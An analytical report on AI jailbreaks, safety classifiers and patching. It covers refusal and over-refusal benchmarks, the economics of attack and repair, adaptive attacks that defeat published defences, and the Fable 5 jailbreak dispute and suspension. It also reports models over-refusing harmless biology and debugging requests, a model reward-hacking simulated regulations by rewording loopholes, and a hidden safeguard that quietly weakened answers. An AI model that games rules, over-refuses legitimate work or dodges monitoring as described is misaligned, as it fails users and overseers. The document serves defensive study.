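Averaging helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Added computation, relative to the first generation | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
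| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly adds much less computation than the earlier one, about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The page also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. In the direct comparison above, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones.

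The evidence that the final system is more robust than earlier ones is weaker than it looks. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the first generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the intermediate systems' rates, a result that low would be unsurprising.

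Attackers have also bypassed such classifiers, and experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. But getting past a classifier can make the model less useful. Two attacks on weak points in the first-generation classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other.

### Why a classifier is quicker to update

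A classifier outputs only a verdict, so a developer has much less to check after retraining it than after retraining the main model. A small classifier also takes little compute to train. The developer can rewrite a rule, generate new examples and replace the classifier without changing the main model.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to block several jailbreak strategies using only one successful example of each, from which a language model wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy. The classifier cut the success rate of the same strategies more than 240-fold and that of modified versions more than 15-fold, while refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The experiment assumed that the developer had already noticed a successful jailbreak, and noticing one may be the slowest step in practice.

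*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version of this process, used to update a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters sold by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and collecting at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the company retrains the classifier. The update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language that the models writing the examples didn't know well.

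An update can also correct overblocking. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones. A version retrained on both kinds caught 98% of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

These are the company's own figures, and they count time only from when somebody has spotted the threat. Some of the "threats" were new content rules, for example on gambling or disputed territory, rather than jailbreaks. The speed also depends on the attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that another updatable classifier adapted to some fixed templates in two update steps, but more slowly and less completely to encoded text and to requests in Zulu.

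### Most blocked requests are harmless

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99 of them. It also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 blocked requests is harmful.

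The developer can change this by raising or lowering the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a request. The next table continues the example with invented figures for a lenient and a strict threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,900 | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
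| Middle | 99 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| Strict | 99.9 | 49,995 | 1 in 501 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting blocks about 1,000 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one caught, and that number rises to about 44,000 when moving from the middle to the strict setting.

Whether that is worth it depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the cost of letting a harmful request through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better on average when

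p × L > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p > B / (B + L). If letting a harmful request through is 1,000 times as costly, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. So it can be reasonable to block a request that is almost certainly innocent. The difficulty is that nobody knows L at all precisely. Many harmful requests lead to no harm, because the person gives up, fails or could have found the answer elsewhere. The developer also picks the threshold, while its users bear most of the cost of wrong blocks.

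A low average refusal rate can still mean that a few people are refused often. A service that refuses 0.05% of all traffic could be refusing every question about virology, if virology makes up 0.05% of the traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that mistaken refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

Base rates also complicate account review. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, an ordinary user who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one block. A toxicologist may set off the classifier every day. Counting blocks would therefore pick out many professionals along with attackers, so a reviewer has to look at what the requests were about.

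### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately set a strict threshold for Fable 5's classifiers, so they block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range of requests a "safety margin" and made it larger than for earlier models. It divides cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing malware, extortion by ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
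| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

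A dual-use request can help both attackers and defenders. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker may type the same words, and the text often doesn't show whether the system's owner has given permission. A classifier therefore can't always tell them apart, however well it reads the request.

Because of this margin, Fable 5 sometimes refuses routine debugging. Anthropic also wants the model to find software flaws that other widely available models can find, but not those that only Fable 5 can. Defenders therefore lose its help where it would add the most, and which flaws it is meant to find changes whenever a competing model improves.

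The classifiers blocked more legitimate work in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic argues that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026, after rewriting the constitution to exempt harmless uses and retraining the classifier, it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional drug development.

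The 85% cut within about two months suggests that most of the early blocking came from a crude classifier and wasn't necessary for safety. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. But it doesn't report how many more of these requests the new version misses, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, the company gave up for the improvement.

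### The safeguard that users couldn't see

When Fable 5 blocks a question about biology or cybersecurity, the user sees a notice that a weaker model will answer. At launch in June 2026, another safeguard deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers without telling the user when it detected a request about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

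Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the hidden safeguard strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use the model for its own frontier research. The next day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible.

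One reason to hide a safeguard is that attackers learn from visible refusals. But a hidden safeguard misleads every honest user it affects by mistake. A programmer who receives a weakened answer may think it is the best the model can do and spend days building on it. Users can't report mistakes they don't notice, so the developer also loses a way to find false positives. Scientists who test the model would get misleading results too.

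Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new safeguards. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, had already described Fable 5's safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Measuring mistaken refusals

A test for over-refusal needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For example, the harmless prompt might ask about the history of a crime, while the adversarial prompt asks for a plan to repeat it. For each adversarial prompt, three language models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the tested model's reply contains usable harmful content. The risk score is the average percentage of questions that most of the three models answer "yes". The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts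 that the tested model refuses.

Among models from 2025 and earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 13 but refused 21% of harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 scored 74 and refused only 0.5%. Models with lower risk scores don't always refuse more harmless prompts, though. Claude 4 Opus, in its reasoning mode, did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures, with a risk score of 25 compared with 30 and a refusal rate of 1.9% compared with 13%. Better training or classifiers can reduce both risk and mistaken refusals.

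Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, asked 19 models for help with protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, in which the task stayed the same while the target protein went from harmless to borderline to dual-use. Refusal rates on these research requests ran from under 1% to about 95%. To see whether a model refuses the right requests, the researchers used Youden's J, which here is

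share of dual-use prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting dual-use prompts, so it must have refused more harmless prompts.

A filter on Anthropic's service probably caused many of these refusals. Nearly all the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, and changing the system prompt moved their refusal rates by at most 7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models in that test. A biologist using such a table to choose a model is therefore comparing services as well as models.

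The ranking also depends on a debatable standard. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin might become a treatment, so refusing these prompts isn't clearly correct. The test doesn't include disguised requests, so Grok 4.20's good judgement about plain ones is little evidence that it resists jailbreaks. Its successor, Grok 4.5, was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's comparison.

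Another test suggests that many models still refuse too little. BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contains 398 biology requests classed as high-risk, meaning that a general user shouldn't get help with them, and 144 harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-highest rate among 13 models. It handled 97.2% of the harmless ones as expected, compared with 97.7% to 100% for the others. At least eleven of the models therefore let through more than a third of the high-risk requests, while all 13 rarely refused harmless ones.

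All these tests are harder to interpret when a model gives partial help. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe completions," which aim to be as useful as possible while leaving out dangerous detail. Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical reaction might get the general principle and safety advice, but no quantities. This suits dual-use questions, where the user's purpose is unclear, although a patient attacker might piece together several partial answers. A test that counts only refusals would miss both the help given and the detail left out. In RefusalBench, nine of 18 leading models often gave such hedged answers to dual-use prompts.

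### Letting professionals through

A classifier works from the text of a request, which can't establish whether the user has a licence or contract for the work. Verified access supplies some of that context by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's Daybreak does something similar for security work.

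Knowing who sent a request can help a developer decide whether to block it. Suppose a request to write an exploit has a 1% chance of being malicious when it comes from an unknown user and a 0.01% chance when it comes from a verified security tester. If allowing a malicious request does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block requests that have more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. The developer should therefore block the unknown user's request and help the tester, even if both requests are worded identically.

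Verification moves some of the mistakes from the classifier to the approval process. A student, a freelance tester or a scientist at a little-known institution may be honest but unable to prove it, and the developer decides whose proof is good enough. Approval also takes time. An approved account is worth more to a thief because it has weaker safeguards.

Identity checks work best against amateurs, because a state weapons programme can employ scientists with genuine credentials. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. A developer that gives verified users wider access still has reason to keep some classifiers running and to review what those users do.

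## Can patching keep pace with probing?

A developer can now update a safety classifier within a day of confirming a new attack. But attackers keep searching between updates, and some keep their findings secret. Sceptics think this cycle will never end, and that relying on patches will eventually lead to disaster. Others think developers don't need to stop every attack, as long as they keep jailbreaks hard to develop and short-lived.

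### Why sceptics expect patching to fail

Scott Alexander made the sceptical case in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, in an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He began with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to write violent scenes. By Alexander's account, Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the rate of failures, and clever prompts still got around the training. He guessed that another 6,000 might halve the rate again, but that the rate might never reach zero.

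If those numbers are taken literally, 60,000 examples would halve the failure rate ten times, making failures about a thousand times rarer. But a user could search a thousand times as fast with a program, and would then find failures as often as before.

Alexander also doubted that making models smarter would alone solve the problem, since ChatGPT could explain why an answer was wrong and then give it anyway. Later evidence mostly supports him. Davies compared models from the 2025 Gray Swan contest and found that capability, measured by a graduate-level science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

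Alexander still expected OpenAI to solve its immediate public-relations problem, because the public was finding thousands of failures for it to train on, for free. He thought that in a few months or years ChatGPT might be about as secure as ordinary computer systems, which "Mossad and a few obsessives" can break while everyone else uses them as intended. This fairly describes the best-protected services in 2026, at least for the most dangerous subjects. His deeper objection was that a developer who learns from failures has to let some of them happen, and can't do that once a single failure would be disastrous.

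The strongest later support for the sceptics comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of these defences had originally been near zero.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
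|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Wording that stresses the user's real task | Over 95% |
| RPO | An optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training that disrupts harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Training to ignore planted instructions | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers | Over 90% |
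| PIGuard | Separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test phrase that planted instructions disturb | Every case tested |
| MELON | A second, hidden run that exposes planted instructions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Some of these defences had looked excellent against older attacks. A standard set of fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two wording defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Circuit breakers were weaker than even Hughes and colleagues' random text changes had suggested.

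Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who broke every defence they faced. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants succeeded 100% of the time. The 100% figure is for the participants collectively, so it does not show how often one person would succeed. The collective figure is the relevant one if people share their jailbreaks.

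Nasr and colleagues' study has less bearing on patching than its title suggests. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks, and most of the other results concern prompt injection. The researchers gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing it would take to break it. Some attacks on classifiers also used the classifier's confidence score, which a commercial service wouldn't normally show. Most importantly, the researchers didn't update the defences as the attackers adapted. A defender who responds to new attacks might do much better, but the results are still good reason not to trust a patch that has been tested only against old ones.

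*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that defending language models is harder than the problems security researchers are used to, such as defending image classifiers. In the standard image problem, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. Even this narrow problem is largely unsolved after a decade of work. An attacker can send a language model any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition, so a developer can't state exactly what a complete fix would have to achieve.

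### Why a developer may not need a complete fix

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that layered defences could be secure enough if they work most of the time. A developer doesn't have to make jailbreaks impossible if it can make them cost more than they are worth, take so long to find that it notices the search, or stop working soon after someone finds them.

Price and lifetime work together. Suppose that finding a jailbreak costs C, and that it then earns the attacker v a day until the developer closes it after τ days. The search pays only if

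v × τ > C

FAR.AI estimates that finding a jailbreak would cost at least $14,000 for either of the two best-protected models it tested. An attacker who spends $14,000 must make $2,000 a day to recover the cost if the jailbreak lasts a week, or the full $14,000 in one day if the developer patches it within a day. Patching seven times as fast therefore deters this attacker as much as making the jailbreak seven times as expensive to find.

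The calculation fails for an attacker who needs only one answer, because all of the value comes on the first day and even a quick patch takes none of it away. It also fits hobbyists poorly. People who attack models for fun or reputation may prefer a hard target, so raising the difficulty could attract the most skilled of them.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nasr and colleagues follow the tradition in cryptography, where a defence should survive an attacker with as much computing power as anyone could realistically have. They don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours. That much resistance might be plenty for a developer trying to deter fraud, but it would be far too little for one trying to keep a weapons programme from getting instructions.

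### How long a jailbreak stays open

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how much speed can achieve. Suppose that attackers find new jailbreaks independently and at random, at an average rate of λ a month, and that each one works for an average of τ months before the developer closes it. The average number open at any moment is then λτ, and the chance that at least one is open is

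1 − e^(−λτ)

The table uses a rate of two new jailbreaks a month.

| Time each jailbreak stays open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.07 | 6% |
| One week | 0.47 | 37% |
| Three months | 6 | 99.8% |

A developer that wanted to get the chance down to 1% would have to close each jailbreak in about three and a half hours.

A jailbreak is open from the moment an attacker finds it, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If the developer takes 30 days to notice each jailbreak and one day to fix it, the chance that at least one is open at any given time is 87%. Halving the repair time leaves that chance at 87%, but noticing each jailbreak after six days instead of 30 lowers it to 37%.

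In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a version of which appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2005, Rescorla uses the term "private exploitation" for the period when the finder and perhaps a few associates use a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about. He cites an estimate of about a month between discovery and disclosure, but warns that there is no good data. The delay can be much longer for jailbreaks, some of which have circulated on Discord for months before reaching more public forums.

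Even a few private jailbreaks can account for most of the time that a model is vulnerable. Suppose two jailbreaks are found each month. One appears on a public forum and lasts a day, while the finder of the other keeps it private for three months. At least one jailbreak is then open 95% of the time, almost entirely because of the private ones. But only people who know about a private jailbreak can use it, so this is much less dangerous than having a public one open 95% of the time.

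The developer also tends to notice a jailbreak sooner when the attacker uses it heavily, so monitoring is weakest against attackers who need only a few uses. If each use has a one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting the developer, a fraudster who needs 10,000 uses will almost certainly be noticed before finishing. An attacker who needs 100 uses has about a 10% chance of being noticed, and one who needs 20 has a 2% chance.

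Real jailbreaks are less tidy than those in the model. A new technique can create many at once, and a good patch can close several. Blocking a reported prompt doesn't fix the jailbreak if a reworded version still works. Jailbreaks can also come back. The forum post *Compendium of problems with RLHF* claims that the January 9, 2023, version of ChatGPT was much easier to jailbreak than the patched December 15 version, because OpenAI had responded to complaints that the chatbot kept repeating that it was an AI. The post gives no supporting measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

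### Can the supply of jailbreaks run out?

If jailbreaks are sparse, each fix removes a meaningful share of those that remain, so attackers will find new ones less and less often. If they are dense, fixing one makes almost no difference to the next search.

Rescorla raised this question about software flaws. He considered a standard model in which a program starts with N flaws and people discover each of them at a constant rate b. The rate of new discoveries after time t is then

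N × b × e^(−bt)

Suppose there are 100 jailbreaks, and each has a 2% chance of being discovered in a given month. Discoveries start at two a month and fall to about one a month after three years. If each jailbreak takes a week to patch after discovery, the chance that at least one known jailbreak is open at any given time falls from 37% to about 20% over that period. If there were instead 10,000 jailbreaks, each a hundred times less likely to be discovered, discoveries would also start at two a month but would fall only to 1.99 after three years.

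In the first six months, attackers would find about 11 jailbreaks in the sparse case and 12 in the dense case, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. A developer may replace a model long before anyone can tell whether its jailbreaks were running out. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and its successor, Astra, in September.

When Rescorla fitted such models to records of real software flaws, he couldn't rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for long periods. He concluded that there was no good evidence that finding and fixing flaws was making software noticeably more secure. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, replied with seven and a half years of data on the operating system OpenBSD and found strong statistical evidence that the rate of discovery had fallen. But 62% of the flaws reported over that time had been there from the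 start, so original flaws were still being found years later. The decline also began later and was slower than Ozment (2005) had estimated in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with age, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer than old code. But *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so a drop in fixes might reflect less effort as well as fewer flaws. Still, the evidence favours a slow depletion of flaws in old, stable software.

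This probably doesn't carry over to language models. OpenBSD's old flaws could run out because much of the old code was kept. In its latest version, 61% of the lines had not changed since the study began. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour on almost any prompt, and a new model may have different weaknesses. Fable 5.1, for example, was much easier to persuade than Fable 5. Some weaknesses do persist, because developers keep using similar data and methods, but nobody has shown that the total number of weaknesses falls from one release to the next.

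A patch to a model also has no exact boundary. A programmer can point to the faulty lines and check that they are gone, but safety training makes a whole range of behaviour less likely, by amounts that vary from prompt to prompt, and may affect similar harmless requests. This makes it hard even to count jailbreaks. For software, Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines of new or altered code in each version. Models have no unit comparable to a line of code, and there is no agreement on when two prompts are the same jailbreak. The existence theorems would imply that jailbreaks never run out, but they don't show whether jailbreaks become rare enough to make a practical difference.

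There is one respect in which a hosted model is easier to protect than ordinary software. Software users can take months to install a fix, and publishing a flaw tells every attacker about it in the meantime. Rescorla therefore argued that reporting a flaw reduces the expected damage only if

p × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw independently. If the public damage is four times the private damage, p has to be above 80%. A company that runs its own model can fix it for everyone at once, before anything becomes public. The public damage is then close to zero, and reporting is worthwhile even if p is small. For a model whose weights people have downloaded, the public damage may never end.

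How much such reports help depends on whether testers find the same jailbreaks that attackers would. When a critic told Rescorla that different people tend to find the same software flaws, he replied that the question was open and needed more study. The question is also open for jailbreaks. Popular techniques overlap because people copy them, but the contrast between AISI's and FAR.AI's results on GPT-5.6 suggests that skilled attackers can try approaches that ordinary testing misses.

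### What happens when both sides adapt

Nasr and colleagues note that training image classifiers against a fixed set of attacks gave little protection, and that robustness improved only when researchers generated new attacks during training. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to a classifier that screens prompts to language models. An attacking program collects techniques from public sources, combines and alters them, and keeps those that work. The classifier trains on the results, the attacking program adjusts to the new classifier, and the cycle repeats as the program's collection grows from 50 techniques to 200.

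By the end of training, the classifier caught 95.0% of harmful prompts, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, the classifier it started from. Training the same classifier once on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker gave 89.6%, so the repeated exchange helped. More importantly for patching, the classifier also got better at stopping kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of its training. The success rate of those attacks fell from 54% to 26%, but only to 49% when the attacker had just its original 50 techniques throughout.

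Patching can therefore close some jailbreaks before anyone finds them, which counts against the strongest version of the dense view. But the attacker kept improving too, and with 150 techniques it got past the classifier from the 50-technique stage 84% of the time. The researchers describe a "recurring attack-defense gap", in which new attacks keep exposing weaknesses that the next classifier has to learn about. A 26% success rate is also still high. If five new kinds of attack each had an independent 26% chance of working on a request, at least one would work 78% of the time.

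DARWIN also gives the defender the advantage that matters most in the open-window model, because the classifier trains directly on the attacker's output. The experiment has no equivalent of a month in which somebody uses a jailbreak without the developer knowing, so a real classifier would fall further behind.

The attacker was allowed up to 60 queries per request on HarmBench, and got harmful answers to 93.7% of requests from GPT-5.5 and 78.2% from Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judged by GPT-4o. Against Claude, choosing at random from 200 techniques found by outside search succeeded only 25.2% of the time. A developer that tests a patch by replaying a long list of known attacks could therefore badly underestimate an attacker who combines techniques and learns from each refusal. However, the 93.7% and 78.2% figures count successes on individual requests, not universal jailbreaks.

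A classifier can also appear to keep up by blocking more requests of every kind. When Qi, Wu and colleagues removed harmless prompts from a classifier's training data, it caught more harmful prompts but, in a test of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, let through only 25%. The version trained with the harmless prompts let through 80%.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to score as highly as possible under simulated regulations, such as the rules on drug patents or airline tickets. The experiment involved no hostile users. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the system added a written rule against it, and training continued under the longer list of rules.

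In five of these simulations, the researchers ran the cycle for 100 rounds. The model usually reached its best score early but kept finding loopholes until the end. Many of the new rules banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the model learned to reword the same trick to comply. Developers make the same mistake when they block the wording of a jailbreak. Raising the penalties as much as twentyfold delayed the discovery of the first loophole but had little effect on how many of the known loopholes the model eventually found.

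This is only an analogy for jailbreaks, because the model could read every patch, while an attacker usually has to infer what a developer has changed. The patches were also sentences in a rulebook, which don't generalise the way DARWIN's classifier did. Liu and colleagues treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measurement of real harm. Loopholes kept appearing, but the later ones generally didn't score higher than the best early ones, and a developer that cares about how valuable a jailbreak is to attackers could accept that.

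Davies reported in December 2025 that, outside the laboratory, his team had developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. He expected attacks to become more complex wherever dedicated people keep trying. Consistent with this, the time his team needs for a jailbreak has risen from minutes to hours, but skilled attackers have not given up.

### Who patching can keep up with

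Patching can't make a model durable against anyone if durability means that no bypass exists, because even a hobbyist can copy an expert's jailbreak. How hard jailbreaks are to find, and whether developers fix them before they do harm, depend much more on the attacker.

Hobbyists now struggle to find universal jailbreaks for the most dangerous subjects on the best-protected services, though not elsewhere. Patching limits the harm they cause fairly well. They like to publish what they find, so the developer learns what to fix, and most of what they extract does little damage in a few days.

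Many criminals won't bother with the best-protected services if a less protected one or an open model can do the job. Those who do need a leading model will keep a working jailbreak to themselves, so it lasts longer. But fraud and extortion at scale require heavy use, which gives a developer that monitors its traffic many chances to notice. Patching can then keep pace economically, by closing jailbreaks before criminals earn back what they spent finding them.

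Well-funded attackers, such as intelligence services, can easily afford a few hours or even weeks of expert work. They can also keep jailbreaks in reserve. A team that finds one a month, each lasting three months, has three available on average and none only 5% of the time. Patching might still interrupt a long cyber operation, which needs many exchanges with the model and leaves more traces. It can't keep pace with a team that needs only a few answers about a weapon, because that team may be finished before the developer discovers the jailbreak.

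## What pressures does the contest put on developers?

In June 2026, the US government learned of a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users for more than two weeks. The threat of such an order gives a developer a strong reason to block more requests. Customers who run into needless refusals press the developer to block fewer, and they can move to a competitor. The developer also depends on outsiders to report jailbreaks, and some of them have good reasons not to report what they find.

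### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public.

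Someone known online as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have got past them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described a method involving several AI agents and, as evidence, published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had bypassed the model's trained refusals without disabling the separate classifiers.

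Pliny and Anthropic were partly using different definitions of "jailbreak". Getting a model to answer after it has refused is a jailbreak of the trained model, even if the classifiers would still stop anything dangerous. Anthropic used the word only for attacks that beat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company could compare the screenshots with its own records, but outsiders had to rely on its account of what it found.

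Researchers at Amazon had also found a bypass. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even those inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

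Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, but it disagreed with the order. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic describing the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic also said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position.

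Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. On June 26, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

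Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. These are the company's own claims, and they cover only that technique. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, so the content of those answers matters as much as the block rate.

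### Did the jailbreak justify the order?

Anthropic mainly argues that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code. If Anthropic is right, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 went offline. But its post omits how many attempts the other models needed and whether the testers gave them hints. Finding a flaw is much easier when someone has already pointed to the right piece of code.

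The government gave only brief reasons in public. According to Bove, it cited national security and the fear that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 suggests a stronger argument. If only safeguards keep the public from using an exceptional hacking tool, and outsiders bypass them within days of launch, officials can't be sure that the next bypass will be as harmless. They may have worried more about later jailbreaks than about this one.

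Anthropic responds to this with a safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a minor jailbreak may unlock some of those without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique did only this, and that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June.

Outside evidence gives this view some support. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement would be striking because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, but the account is Anthropic's own. FAR.AI's search in July also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although Anthropic had added the new classifier by then.

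Other experts are more worried about narrow jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that even narrow jailbreaks are dangerous in high-risk subjects. Their example is the Fable 5 jailbreak, which they call "alleged". Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

Even someone who shares the government's fears could object to restricting access by nationality, because a jailbreak works for any user. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have blocked foreign hospitals from using Fable 5 to secure their computers while leaving it available to American criminals.

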